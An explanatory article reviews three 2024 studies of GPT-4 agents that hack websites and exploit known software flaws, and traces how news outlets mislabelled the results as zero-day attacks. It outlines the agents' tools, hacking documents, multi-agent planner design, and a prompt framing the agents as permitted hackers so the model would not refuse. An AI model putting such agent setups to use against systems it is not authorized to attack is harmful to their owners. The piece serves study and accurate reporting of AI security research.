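# How the press and governments received the 2024 studies of language-model agents that hack

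## What did the 2024 experiments test and find?

In 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues, computer scientists at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, published three papers on whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model, could break into computer systems without human guidance. In February, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (the website paper) tested the model on websites that the researchers had built for the purpose. In April, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (the one-day paper) tested it on flaws in real software that other people had already found and published. In June, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (the agent-teams paper) tested a system of several cooperating agents on published flaws whose descriptions were withheld from the agents.

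The results appeared in news stories, government risk assessments and debates over AI legislation, and many reports said that AI could now exploit "zero-days". But the best-known figure, 87%, comes from the one-day paper and is the success rate of an agent that was given the public description of each flaw. All of these results are for versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and early 2024, running in agent software from the same period, so they don't measure what later models can do.

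### Agents, flaws and success rates

A language model by itself only produces text. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a browser and a terminal (a window for typing commands to a computer), so that it can choose and carry out a series of actions on its own. The model proposes an action, ordinary software executes it and returns the result as text, and the model proposes the next action. Daniel Kang, a co-author of all three papers, explained in IT Brew's *Teams of GPT-4 agents prove adept at autonomously exploiting zero days* (2024) that a chatbot, unlike an agent, has no access to the website under attack, so a human has to relay what is there, imperfectly.

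A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its creator did not intend, and exploiting it means using it that way. Researchers who find a flaw in a product normally tell the maker first so that the maker can release a fix. Many flaws then get an entry in a public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The text of the entry, called the CVE description, identifies the flaw and the affected software but often gives no step-by-step instructions for an attack.

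A one-day vulnerability is a flaw that is public but still unpatched on the system an attacker would target. For example, a CVE entry from September 2021, one of those in the one-day paper, concerns a critical flaw in a WordPress add-on that lets an outsider send commands to the site's database. Suppose a sports club's website uses this add-on, and the maker has released a fix that the club hasn't installed. The club then has a one-day vulnerability. A zero-day vulnerability, in ordinary security usage, is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so the club could not have protected itself by updating.

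Apart from one small trial on live websites, the researchers ran their experiments in sandboxes, which are isolated copies of a system where an attack harms nobody.

The researchers also reported success in two ways. The best-of-five rate ("pass at 5" in the papers) is the share of flaws that the agent exploited at least once in five attempts. The single-attempt rate ("overall success rate") is the share of all individual attempts that succeeded. If an agent made five attempts at each of 15 flaws and succeeded exactly once on ten of them, it would score 67% on the first measure and 13% (10 of 75 attempts) on the second. The researchers treated best-of-five as the main measure because an intruder needs to get in only once. The single-attempt rate is closer to what one should expect from running the agent once.

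### The website paper

The website paper covered 15 well-known types of flaw, which Fang and colleagues rated as easy (four), medium (six) or hard (five). They included SQL injection, in which the attacker types database commands into a form meant for ordinary text; cross-site scripting (XSS), which plants a malicious script in a page that other people trust; and cross-site request forgery (CSRF), which tricks a logged-in user into sending a request the attacker has prepared. The test sites had a working front end, back end and database. Each flaw came with a goal, such as stealing private user information. An attempt failed if the agent had not reached the goal after ten minutes, the time limit of the OpenAI interface the group used.

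GPT-4 could operate a browser, a terminal and a Python interpreter, and could consult six documents on hacking from the public web: one general, two on SQL injection, two on XSS and one on server-side request forgery, an attack that makes a server open an address it should refuse. None contained instructions for the test sites. A detailed prompt encouraged the model to be creative, try different strategies, pursue promising ones to the end and change course after a failure. The model's task was to hack the website, and the prompt did not name the flaw.

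Under these conditions, GPT-4 exploited 11 of the 15 flaws (73.3%) at least once in five attempts, and 42.7% of individual attempts succeeded. It succeeded in all five attempts on two flaws, simple SQL injection and CSRF. The researchers suspected that its training data contained many examples of both, since teachers of web security use them so often. It succeeded only once in five attempts on each of three other flaws, two of them rated hard, and failed every attempt on four more. If every attempt on every flaw had had an independent 42.7% chance of success, GPT-4 would have exploited about 94% of the flaws within five attempts (1 − 0.573⁵). The actual rate was about 20 points lower because the successes were concentrated on the easier flaws.

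Some of the attacks took many steps. A "SQL union" attack, in which the agent works out the structure of a database and then extracts data from it, took 44 actions on average. Of the other models tested, GPT-3.5 managed only one simple SQL injection, and eight open-source models completed none of the attacks, although one of them, OpenChat 3.5, attempted the correct kind of attack about a quarter of the time.

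Without the documents and the detailed prompt, GPT-4's success rate fell from 73.3% to 13%, and the agent exploited none of the hard flaws when either one was removed. The 73.3% therefore reflects the combination of model, tools, documents and instructions, although the code connecting them could be as short as 85 lines.

The group then ran a separate trial on about 50 live websites. They left out sites whose design made a flaw unlikely and looked for older ones, which they hypothesized were unmaintained. GPT-4 found one flaw, an XSS vulnerability on a site that recorded no personal information. The researchers tried to warn the site's creator but could not find contact details. The find is evidence that the agent could work outside the laboratory. But because the sample was chosen for its weakness, the result cannot be used to estimate how many ordinary websites such an agent could break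 into. The 73.3% figure does not apply to ordinary websites either.

The researchers also compared the cost of using the agent with that of hiring a security analyst, as a rough guide only. A run cost about $4.19 in OpenAI fees, which they divided by the single-attempt success rate to get $9.81 per success. They estimated about $80 for the analyst, assuming $50 an hour and five attempts of 20 minutes each.

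### The one-day paper

In the one-day paper, the same group called its February test sites "toy" exercises that did not reflect real deployments, so its new benchmark used real software. Of the 15 flaws in the benchmark, 14 came from the CVE list (two of them under a single CVE number) and one, ACIDRain, came from a 2017 academic paper by Warszawski and Bailis. ACIDRain exploits the way a database handles simultaneous requests, and thieves had used a form of it against a cryptocurrency exchange, causing $50 million in damages. The researchers recreated it on WooCommerce, a platform for online shops. Most of the other flaws were in websites and web software, but the set also included a tool for running software containers and some Python packages. Eight of the 15 were rated high or critical in severity.

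The way Fang and colleagues selected the flaws limits how far their result generalizes. They had to rebuild each vulnerable system in a sandbox, which ruled out closed-source products. They also dropped open-source flaws they could not reproduce because a component was missing or broken or the CVE description was too vague. An agent that relies on the description presumably does better on this set than it would on the CVE list as a whole.

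The agent was again a small program, 91 lines of code, with a browser, a terminal, web search, file editing and a code interpreter. The researchers prompted it to be persistent and creative, and it could retrieve the CVE description of the flaw. With the description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once in five attempts, a rate of 86.7% (rounded to 87% in the abstract). Its single-attempt success rate was 40%. It failed on Iris, a web application whose menus the agent could not navigate, and on Hertzbeat, where the detailed description was in Chinese and the prompt in English. The researchers thought this difference in language might have confused the model.

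A model might have seen a published flaw, or even a finished attack on it, in its training data, so the researchers compared dates. GPT-4's training data ended on 6 November 2023, and 11 of the 15 flaws became public after that. The agent exploited nine of these 11 (82%), so memory of the training data cannot explain most of its successes. The agent could also search the web, however, and the comparison does not show whether it found useful material there while it worked.

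The researchers then removed the description, and the best-of-five rate fell from 87% to 7%, or one flaw out of 15. The agent identified the right vulnerability in five of the 15 cases but exploited only one of those five. Fang and colleagues concluded that uncovering a vulnerability is harder than exploiting it, and the ten flaws the agent never identified support that conclusion. But the agent also failed to exploit four flaws it had identified, so the description seems to have helped it carry out the attack as well as know what to look for.

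The agent did not make up for the missing description by searching longer. It took 21.3 actions on average without it and 24.3 with it. The researchers suspected that the limited amount of text the model could handle at once was part of the reason, and proposed a separate planner and subordinate agents as a remedy. (They also reported that GPT-4 identified 55.6% of the flaws published after its cutoff. That is five out of nine, whereas the benchmark had 11 such flaws, so this figure is hard to square with the rest.)

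Every other method scored 0% even with the descriptions. The other models were GPT-3.5 and eight open-source systems; the comparison did not include the leading models of OpenAI's commercial rivals. The group also tried ZAP and Metasploit, two open-source vulnerability scanners used by professional testers. The scanners found none of the 15 flaws in the benchmark, but the researchers could not run them on several of the flaws, such as those in Python packages, and noted that the scanners cannot exploit flaws autonomously.

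The researchers calculated a cost of $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for half an hour of an expert's time. At OpenAI's request, they left the prompt out of the public version of the paper, so anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment had to ask them for it. Security specialists objected within the month, including Rohlf (2024), who disputed the paper's conclusions in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*.

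### The agent-teams paper

The agent-teams paper tested the case in which the single agent had failed, where it was given no description of the flaw. A single agent that has started on one kind of attack struggles to go back and try another, and a long series of web pages soon fills the space the model has for text. Fang and colleagues therefore divided the job among several agents in a system called HPTSA (for "hierarchical planning and task-specific agents"). A planner explores the website and decides which kinds of attack to try on which pages. It passes instructions to a manager, which picks from six specialist agents. Four of these each focus on one type of flaw, one operates the ZAP scanner, and one is a general web hacker. The manager also collects the results of earlier runs and can send a specialist back with more detailed instructions.

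One run against flusity, a program for managing website content, shows how the work was divided among the agents. The XSS specialist went first, with only a generic instruction to look for XSS flaws. On its first try, it logged in but did not reach the administration page. On its second, it successfully planted a script in a post, but this was not the flaw under test. On its third, it reached a gallery add-on and exploited the flaw described in the CVE entry. The SQL specialist then failed three times. Finally, the CSRF specialist was given the narrower task of examining the administration page's menus and actions, and it exploited a second published flaw on its first attempt.

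As the example implies, the agents had a login for the site. In the version of *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* in the proceedings of EACL, a computational-linguistics conference, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026) state that they adapted the prompts for each vulnerability to supply necessary information such as a user account. The prompts also presented the agents as well-meaning hackers with the owner's permission, to keep the model from refusing, and the specialist agents had documents on their own type of attack. The agents did not have the CVE description, and the researchers checked by hand that none of them looked up the flaw with a search engine.

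The paper's abstract describes zero-days as flaws "unknown to the agent ahead of time", and the experiment matches that description, although the paper's text defines them as flaws unknown to whoever runs the system. Every flaw in the benchmark was already public, with a CVE number and a publication date between February and May 2024, but the agents did not know about them because the version of GPT-4 they used had a December 2023 cutoff. *AutoPentest* (2025), a paper on a later system of hacking agents, puts the term in quotation marks and notes that it usually refers to publicly unknown flaws. Other readers took it in the usual sense, and *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) credits the agent teams with exploiting "unpublished, previously unknown vulnerabilities".

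The results of *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) differ between versions. The March 2025 revision uses a benchmark of 14 flaws instead of 15, as does the EACL version.

| | First preprint, June 2024 | EACL version, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the benchmark | 15 in the text, 14 in the tables | 14 |
| Best-of-five rate | 53% | 42% |
| Single-attempt rate | 33.3% (18% in the cost estimate) | 18% |
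| Best-of-five rate compared with a single agent without the description | 2.7 times as high | 2.0 times as high |
| Best-of-five advantage of a single agent with the description over the team | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |

The headline result of June 2024, 53%, corresponds to eight flaws out of 15, but the same document lists 14 flaws, and no whole number out of 14 gives 53%. The 42% fits six out of 14, rounded down. The preprint reports a single-attempt success rate of 33.3% in its results, but its cost estimate divides $4.39 per run by a success rate of 18% to get $24.39 per exploit. At 33.3%, the estimate would have been about $13. The 18% rate, which later became the official one, was therefore in the preprint from the beginning.

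The two versions tested slightly different things, so not all of the difference in their results is a correction. In the second version, the group replaced two flaws, in WPZest and Reportico, with two that had higher severity ratings, in Dolibarr and Zabbix. The group also gave the SQL specialist sqlmap, a standard tool for SQL injection, which had been left out at first because it did not work within OpenAI's ten-minute limit. The list of flaws is so short that exploiting one more or one fewer changes the best-of-five rate by about seven percentage points.

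After the revision, a team of agents still outperformed a single agent. When Zhu and colleagues removed the hierarchy and picked specialists at random, the best-of-five rate was six times lower. MetaGPT, a general-purpose system of cooperating agents, exploited nothing, and neither did HPTSA when it ran on two large open-source models. The researchers had built HPTSA around GPT-4, and it did slightly worse with OpenAI's later reasoning model o3, at 36% best-of-five and 16% per attempt. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the reference documents without adapting them to the target site.

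The team of agents failed to exploit some flaws because they were hard to find. One, in the ticketing software alf.io, required a web address that appeared nowhere on the site. Another lay behind a page with no visible input field, so the agents had nowhere to type an attack. Both versions warn that a benchmark of only web flaws in open-source software may be a biased sample, and the EACL version adds that the sandboxes differed from real environments. The first preprint also points out that exploiting a flaw is only part of an attack, since an intruder must typically then move through the victim's other systems before doing harm. None of the three papers measured that later stage.

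## How did known flaws come to be reported as zero-days?

All 15 flaws behind the 87% figure were public before the researchers tried GPT-4 on them. Yet before the end of April 2024, several websites had reported that GPT-4 could exploit zero-days. The description of the flaws changed in small steps, starting with the word "patched".

### What "not patched" meant

In the one-day paper, Fang and colleagues define one-day vulnerabilities as those "that have been disclosed but not patched in a system". "Patched" can mean that the maker has released a fix or that an operator has installed it. The researchers meant the second, as the words "in a system" suggest. In the next sentence they explain that many organisations don't install security patches right away, which leaves them open to attack.

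A CVE entry also usually means that a fix exists. Fang and colleagues write, in explaining why they left out closed-source products, that CVEs "are typically publicly disclosed after the vendor patches the software". They don't state which of their 15 flaws had a fix, so a few may have had none. But nothing in the paper suggests that all 15 lacked one, and it would be surprising if the older flaws did. One had been in the CVE list since September 2021 and two others since July 2023.

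The paper's short formal model of a system, S, over time, t, leaves room for a different reading. The flaw is discovered at t = 0, becomes public at t = 1, and is patched at t = n. The study concerns the period between 1 and n. If S is one company's server, t = n is the day the company installs the fix. If S is a software product, t = n is the day the maker releases the fix, so no fix exists during the period studied. The sentence about slow installation points to the first reading, but the model fits either.

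The Register, a British technology news site, covered the paper on 17 April and defined a one-day vulnerability as one that has been "disclosed but not patched". This omits the words "in a system" from the researchers' definition, so someone who read only the definition could easily conclude that no patches had come out yet. Readers can work out the intended meaning from the rest of the article, which quotes Kang's hope that the work will encourage people to update their software regularly "when security patches come out".

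### From "no patch" to "zero-day"

TechSpot, another technology site, published that conclusion. In *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities all by itself*, Maruccia described the test set as 15 zero-day vulnerabilities and added that "there were no available bug fixes or patches at the time of testing". The paper contains no such statement. Maruccia also reported that Kang had highlighted GPT-4's ability to exploit "0-day flaws" that open-source scanners miss. Kang made the same comparison in the e-mail that The Register quoted, but wrote only of "certain exploits".

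Maruccia did report the experiment's main condition, writing that the agents could exploit the flaws "provided they have access to detailed descriptions of such flaws". He also passed on Kang's advice to update software regularly, which helps only when an update fixes the flaw. He thus described GPT-4 as needing the full CVE description to exploit a "publicly disclosed zero-day flaw".

That phrase can make sense, because people in computer security don't all define "zero-day" in the same way. In June, the security writer Schneier (2024) discussed the agent-teams paper in *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, and one commenter argued that a flaw remains a zero-day "until there is a patch available". Another quoted a Wikipedia passage that allowed the same usage. By this definition, a publicly known flaw is still a zero-day if nobody has released a fix, so a writer who believes that no fixes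 existed can call the flaws zero-days without contradicting himself. Maruccia may have used the wrong word because he mistakenly believed that there were no patches.

The trade magazine Security Today used the term "zero-day" but defined it almost exactly as the researchers had defined a one-day vulnerability. In *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Dirks defined zero-days as flaws "that have been identified in computer systems but haven't been patched" and mentioned that GPT-4 had received a description of each flaw. Anyone who knew the term only from this article would have come away with a roughly correct idea of the experiment, but a security professional who saw the headline would have expected flaws unknown to the software's makers.

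iGuRu, a Greek technology site, changed the researchers' own words. Where the abstract has "15 one-day vulnerabilities", iGuRu's version, in quotation marks and credited to the study's authors, has "15 zero days". The article then explains that the term "one day vulnerability" or zero day refers to security gaps that are public but not fixed. The English text still has Greek words in it and some strange phrases ("carelessness vulnerabilities"), so it is probably a translation of a Greek article, which may account for part of the damage to the quotation. It is harder to blame translation for the sentence that treats the two terms as equivalent.

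GPT-4's 7% score without the descriptions, also reported in the one-day paper, was closer to what these headlines described. Fang and colleagues later called this test the "zero-day exploit" setting in the agent-teams paper. By that usage, the headlines applied the name of this test to the 87% that GPT-4 scored with the descriptions.

### Who took the story from whom

Two stories dated 23 April credit TechSpot, and they treated its version in opposite ways.

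Creative Collaboration's *GPT-4 can exploit zero-day security vulnerabilities* (2024) presents its contents as "a study reported by TechSpot". It says GPT-4 attacked systems through "undisclosed vulnerabilities, known as zero-day flaws", whereas Maruccia had at least called the flaws publicly disclosed. It also drops the statement that GPT-4 needs a description of the flaw, but keeps Kang's warning about detailed vulnerability reports, which could hardly exist for undisclosed flaws. The text appears to be a copy of a story from Mashable, a much larger site. It has a Mashable newsletter heading in the middle, and one of its sentences is quoted and credited to Mashable in *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites* (Adams, 2024), a publicity article from the researchers' own university. Adams quotes the sentence in a round-up of press coverage and does not mention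 the zero-day label.

The other story, on the technology site BGR, drew on the paper itself. Siegal (2024), in *GPT-4 can exploit security flaws on its own, study shows*, noted that TechSpot had "spotted" the study but did not mention TechSpot's error. He correctly called the flaws one-day vulnerabilities, reported the fall to 7% without the descriptions and quoted from the paper's conclusion.

The other April stories do not credit another outlet. Dirks names none, and iGuRu credits only the paper, although its article closely resembles The Register's. It covers the same points in much the same order, including the absence of Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro from the test, which the paper does not discuss. Since "disclosed but not patched" is easily changed to "zero-day", several writers may have made the change independently. "Zero-day" also appears in the explanation attached to *GPT-4 Demonstrated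 Capable of Autonomously Exploiting Real-World Security Vulnerabilities* (2024), an entry in the incident database run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation.

Other outlets avoided the mistake. Axios' *AI models inch closer to hacking on their own* (2024) refers to "known security vulnerabilities" in its first sentence. IBM's *ChatGPT 4 can exploit 87% of one-day vulnerabilities* and Jackson's TechRepublic story, *OpenAI's GPT-4 Can Autonomously Exploit 87% of One-Day Vulnerabilities, Study Finds*, both use the researchers' term, "one-day", in their headlines. Dark Reading, a security news site that Adams quotes, wrote of "exploits for public vulnerabilities" and warned that "diligent patching will no longer be optional".

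Dark Reading's warning shows why the choice of word mattered in practice. An organisation can protect itself against attacks on one-day vulnerabilities by installing fixes faster, and some IT teams take as long as a month, according to Axios as quoted by Adams. If a flaw is public but has no fix, the organisation can still switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks on it. It can do neither if only the attacker knows about the flaw. A manager who believed the TechSpot headline might have concluded that prompt updating would not help, although Kang recommended it.

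### The reader who noticed

In the comments under Maruccia's TechSpot story, at least one reader correctly pointed out that the paper uses "one day" throughout. The reader quoted Maruccia's sentence about the CVE description and wrote, "By definition, such descriptions do not exist for zero day vulnerabilities." That is true under the strict definition of a zero-day as a secret vulnerability, which not everyone uses.

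A second reader objected to "all by itself" and argued that GPT-4 had merely looked up attacks it had seen in training. That understates what GPT-4 did, since nine of the flaws it exploited became public after its training data ended.

The story with these comments under it still has its original headline and its claim about missing patches. Neither it nor the zero-day stories by Dirks and iGuRu have a correction notice.

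### June 2024: the word in the title

The agent-teams paper, which appeared two months later, used "zero-day" in its title, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, so journalists no longer had to supply the term themselves. New Atlas took both the term and the percentage in its headline, *GPT-4 autonomously hacks zero-day security flaws with 53% success rate*, from the first version of the paper. Checking that headline against the paper would have confirmed it, whereas checking TechSpot's against the one-day paper would have turned up a different term.

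The text of the article is less accurate than the headline. New Atlas wrote that the agents had worked with "previously-unknown, real-world 'zero day' exploits" and defined zero-days as "vulnerabilities that aren't yet known". The flaws were unknown to the agents but already public in the CVE list. New Atlas also described one-day vulnerabilities as known flaws "for which a fix hasn't yet been released", repeating the misreading of "patched" that had caused confusion in April. Together, the two definitions give the impression that GPT-4 had progressed in two months from exploiting known but unfixed flaws to exploiting undiscovered ones.

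Four of the 14 flaws in the agent-teams paper's benchmark had already appeared in the one-day paper's benchmark, under the same CVE numbers. They are in the programs Travel Journal, flusity, LedgerSMB and alf.io. Fang and colleagues based the label on what they told the agent, so they called these flaws one-day vulnerabilities in April and zero-day vulnerabilities in June, even though the flaws had been public for longer by then.

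Withholding the CVE description affected the results. GPT-4 exploited the alf.io flaw at least once in five attempts in April, when it had the description, but the team of agents did not exploit it in June without one. The team did better on flusity's cross-site request forgery flaw. Without a description, the single agent had typically tried only one type of attack on that flaw. So the agent-teams paper measured the ability to search a site for a flaw without being told what it was, which the 87% figure did not cover. The flaws were of the same kind as in the April study.

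New Atlas's wording also spread. This Week Health's *GPT-4 autonomously hacks zero-day security flaws with 53% success rate* is a short summary that uses the same headline and names New Atlas as its source. Tech Newsday's *GPT-4 Autonomously Hacks Zero-Day Security Flaws with 53% Success Rate* (2024) adds the words "Cornell Study" to the headline and explains zero-days as "previously unknown security flaws". The researchers were at Illinois. Cornell University runs the website where they posted the paper, and New Atlas had listed "Cornell University" in its source line. Tech Newsday does not credit New Atlas. Neither outlet added a correction notice to its story.

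IT Brew wrote of "real zero-day vulnerabilities", which is stronger than anything in the abstract. The researchers wrote "real-world, zero-day vulnerabilities" there, and "real-world" distinguishes flaws in actual software from practice exercises. But IT Brew added in the same sentence that all the flaws had been discovered after GPT-4's training data ended, so an attentive reader could work out that somebody had found them before the agents did.

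Schneier, who reprinted the abstract on his blog on 17 June, read it more carefully than most. "The LLMs aren't finding new vulnerabilities," he wrote, and he took "zero-days" to mean that the models had not been trained on these flaws. He then asked readers to imagine combining such a system with another AI that does find new vulnerabilities in code. His description makes the agents' task sound a little easier than it was, because they had to locate each flaw on the site themselves. But unlike the New Atlas story, it distinguishes the experiment from the discovery of flaws that nobody knows about.

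### Was "zero-day" a fair name?

Commenters on Schneier's blog argued about the term for the rest of that day. One, SHL, insisted that a zero-day is a flaw that someone has discovered but that the maker and the public don't know about, and that a respected security blog should use the word that way. Another, Winter, replied that the researchers had defined their term in their paper's abstract and that anyone discussing their data should use that definition.

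Winter had a point. Fang and colleagues were open about how they used the terms, and they acknowledge in the body of the paper that the terms differ from source to source.

There is also a practical reason for testing agents on known flaws. Experimenters need to know what counts as success to calculate a success rate, and the researchers included only flaws they could exploit by hand, which is impossible with flaws nobody has found. The alternative is to run agents on current software and check what they report. That can produce real discoveries, but it can't yield a success rate because nobody knows how many flaws the agents missed. A benchmark of this kind therefore has to simulate unknown flaws by withholding information from the agent.

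The simulation is reasonable, within limits. Each of these flaws was first published between February and May 2024. If the agents had no information about a flaw, their task was the same as it would have been the day before publication, when the flaw may well have been a true zero-day. A success in June is therefore some evidence that the same system could have exploited the flaw earlier.

The benchmark does not meet the other definition, in the body of the paper, however, because anyone running one of these programs could have looked up the flaw. Fang and colleagues write that zero-days are particularly harmful because whoever runs the system can't take precautions against them, and they cite a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş. Clive Robinson, one of Schneier's commenters, had traced the term to the same study. That study defines a zero-day attack as one that exploits a flaw "that has not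 been disclosed publicly", which excludes all 14 flaws.

Robinson concluded that the profession has no agreed definition, and the comments support him. Besides Bilge and Dumitraş's definition, readers offered one based on whether a fix exists and another, from a report by the research organisation RAND, that counts the days a software maker has known about the flaw. All of these depend on what the makers, the defenders or the public know or have done, and none depends on whether the attacker knows about the flaw. The variety of usage that Fang and colleagues mention therefore gives little support to the sense used in their abstract. If the attacker's ignorance were enough, a flaw from 2012 would become a zero-day whenever a hacker who had never read about it found it, even on a system whose owner had neglected to update it for years.

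Somebody had already found every flaw in the benchmark, and the researchers had managed to reproduce it. Flaws that nobody has noticed may be harder to find on average, in which case the rate from the benchmark would be too high for them. Kang told IT Brew that nothing prevents an attacker from using the same method on zero-days today. That may well be right, but it is an inference from an experiment that tested only publicly known flaws.

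The term "zero-day" is defensible as the name of a test condition when the definition appears next to it, but in a title, without a definition, it was bound to suggest flaws that nobody knew about. Journalists read it that way, and so did some researchers. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, published almost two years later, correctly describes the April flaws as "disclosed but unpatched" but wrongly treats the June flaws as unpublished.

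## Which limits on the results reached readers, and which were lost?

Writers who called the flaws "one-day" or "known" vulnerabilities avoided the error behind the zero-day stories. But to judge the 87% figure, readers also needed to know that the agent had a description of each flaw, that it scored only 7% without the descriptions, that the test covered 15 flaws, that the agent had five attempts at each one, and that it attacked copies in a sandbox.

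Five reports illustrate how these facts could be reported or omitted. They are not a representative sample of the coverage, so they can't show how common each omission was. The popular-science magazine New Scientist covered the website paper in a story headlined, according to Adams, "GPT-4 developer tool can hack websites without human help". The other four reports are about the one-day paper. The technology discussion site Slashdot excerpted The Register's story as *GPT-4 Can Exploit Real Vulnerabilities By Reading Security Advisories* (2024). Dark Reading published *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories* (2024) on 18 April. IBM published an article on its website, and Waters (2024) wrote *UIUC Study* for Campus Technology, a magazine about technology in higher education.

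In the table, "early" means within the first three paragraphs and "late" means after them. The New Scientist row covers only the headline. The Register row covers only the excerpt that Slashdot's readers saw, so a "no" there does not apply to the full story.

| Report | Agent had a description | 7% without it | 15 flaws | Five attempts | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Scientist (headline) | does not apply | does not apply | no | no | no |
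| The Register, as excerpted by Slashdot | headline | no | early | no | only for the website paper |
| Dark Reading | headline | no | late | no | no |
| IBM | early | late | early | no | no |
| Campus Technology (Waters) | early | late | late | no | no |

All four reports on the one-day paper mentioned that the agent was given descriptions of the flaws and that it was tested on 15 of them. Two reported that its success rate was 7% without the descriptions. None mentioned that the agent had five attempts at each flaw or made clear that it attacked them in a sandbox.

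Fang and colleagues put the first three facts in the abstract of the one-day paper and the other two only in the body, where the five attempts appear under the jargon "pass at 5". Some journalists did read past the abstract. Dark Reading and IBM both explained why the agent failed on Iris and Hertzbeat, and IBM reported how often GPT-4 identified the right flaw without a description. These details are in the same few pages as the missing facts.

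### A description the agent had, or one it needed

A report that mentions the description but omits the agent's 7% success rate without it doesn't show how much the agent depended on that description. The words "Just by Reading Threat Advisories" in Dark Reading's headline make the advisory sound like proof of how little the agent needs, when the agent could do almost nothing without it. IBM and Waters gave both numbers, so their readers could see that the description was a requirement. Waters also concluded that GPT-4 is adept at exploiting known flaws but struggles to identify them independently.

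A headline has room to mention that GPT-4 worked from descriptions of the vulnerabilities. The German technology site heise online ran a short *l+f* item whose title includes "GPT-4 reads descriptions of security vulnerabilities and exploits them", which is accurate.

Slashdot's excerpt from the abstract left out the 7% figure. The excerpt ends with an ellipsis after the scanners' score of 0%, and the figure appears in the next sentence, which begins with "Fortunately".

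The researchers ran both their earlier attacks on websites and their new attacks in sandboxes, and only the software was more realistic the second time. But the excerpt mentions a sandbox only once, placing the earlier attacks "in a sandboxed environment" and the new ones in "real-world systems", so a reader could also reasonably but wrongly infer that the researchers had moved from the laboratory to live targets.

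The comments under the excerpt give some idea of what readers took in. Many were about whether language models can program at all. But when one commenter complained that the agent might have looked up the answers online, another replied that the headline made it "quite clear" that GPT-4 worked by reading security advisories, so at least one reader had noticed that condition. A third argued that it wouldn't matter if 99% of the exploits failed, because an attacker only needs one to work occasionally. The researchers gave a similar reason for counting the best of five attempts, which the excerpt does not mention.

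### Help before the agent starts

New Scientist's phrase "without human help" is accurate for the time the agent was running. Before that, the researchers had given it the six hacking documents and the detailed prompt, and it did far worse without them. Adams wrote in the university's own article that the agent could hack websites "without prompting". He probably meant without step-by-step guidance, but in this field a prompt is the text that gives a model its instructions, and this result depended on one.

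Adams mentioned the six documents and the sandboxes, and he wrote "Under certain conditions" near the start. He left out the 15 flaws and the five attempts, although he quoted the sentence from the website paper that contains the 73.3%. In the paper, that sentence includes the words "11 out of 15, pass at 5" in brackets. Adams either cut them or used an earlier version that lacked them. He also called the GPT-4 tool "open source", which could make readers think that open-source models had succeeded, when every one that Fang and colleagues tested had failed.

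### "87% of the time"

IBM's article reported that ChatGPT exploited the flaws "87% of the time" but left out that it had five attempts at each one. Only 30 of the 75 individual attempts (40%) succeeded, but a reader would take the article to mean that nearly nine in ten did.

In a sandbox, four failed attempts only add to the attacker's OpenAI bill. On a live site, a failed attempt may alert the operator or crash the program, and the attacker may never get a fifth. The best-of-five rate fairly measures what an attacker can achieve when failures have no consequences, so a reader who knows about the five attempts also needs to know about the sandbox.

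IBM's article also understates one limit. It calls the fall from 87% to 7% "an 80% decrease", but that is a fall of 80 percentage points. The number of flaws exploited fell from 13 to one, a 92% decrease. The article attributes the fall to the loss of the "CVE code", which sounds like the flaw's identifying number, but the researchers had withheld the flaw's description.

Gregory (2024), who wrote that article, reconsidered the study in a September 2024 follow-up for IBM, whose title adds the question "Is it really that impressive?" She wondered how a human professional would have done on the same tasks, and she interviewed Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology, who questioned the 87% figure. The one-day paper does not answer her question, because it compares the agent with human experts only on cost.

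### From 15 flaws to "most public vulnerabilities"

Fang and colleagues wrote that GPT-4 could exploit "87% of these vulnerabilities", meaning the 15 in their benchmark. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT can craft attacks based on chip vulnerabilities* kept that limit in its text, with "87% of vulnerabilities tested". The headline of IBM's article and the subheading of TechRadar's *Could ChatGPT be the next big cybersecurity worry* applied the claim to one-day vulnerabilities in general. Dark Reading widened it further in its first sentence, to "most public vulnerabilities affecting real-world systems today". The summary in the OECD's incident database, labelled "AI generated", gives "an 87% success rate" without the number of flaws.

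IBM, TechRadar and Dark Reading all gave the number of flaws, 15, further down in their articles, so an attentive reader could correct the first impression. But readers couldn't tell from the number alone that the researchers had kept only flaws they could reproduce, which makes the 15 a poor sample of all public flaws.

The remaining flaws are also fairly similar. Five of the 15 are cross-site scripting flaws, and 11 became public between 31 January and 18 March 2024. The benchmark contains nothing comparable to the paper's example of a sophisticated attack, which combined several iPhone exploits and bypassed the phone's memory protections.

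The words "affecting real-world systems today" add a claim, since the experiment did not measure how many systems were still running vulnerable versions of the software.

The text of the Tom's Hardware article was careful, but its headline wrongly suggested that the targets were chips. None of the 15 flaws was in a chip. According to Adams, the article also mentioned Spectre and Meltdown, two well-known processor flaws, which may explain the headline.

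### "87% of critical-severity CVEs"

New Atlas made a different mistake in the background to its June story on the agent-teams paper. It wrote that GPT-4, "if given" the CVE list, had been able to exploit "87% of critical-severity CVEs on its own". Tech Newsday repeated the claim in almost the same words. The claim probably comes from the abstract of the one-day paper, which says that the 15 flaws "include ones categorized as critical severity". The abstract describes only some of the flaws as critical, but New Atlas described all of them that way.

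Only two of the 15 flaws that Fang and colleagues list are rated critical, both with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. GPT-4 exploited one, the database flaw in a WordPress add-on, but failed to exploit the other, which is in a monitoring tool called Hertzbeat. The WordPress flaw had been public for more than two years when GPT-4's training data ended, so that data may have included information about it. The Hertzbeat flaw was published after the training data ended. Dark Reading reported in April that the agent had failed to exploit this "critical" bug, two months before New Atlas published its story.

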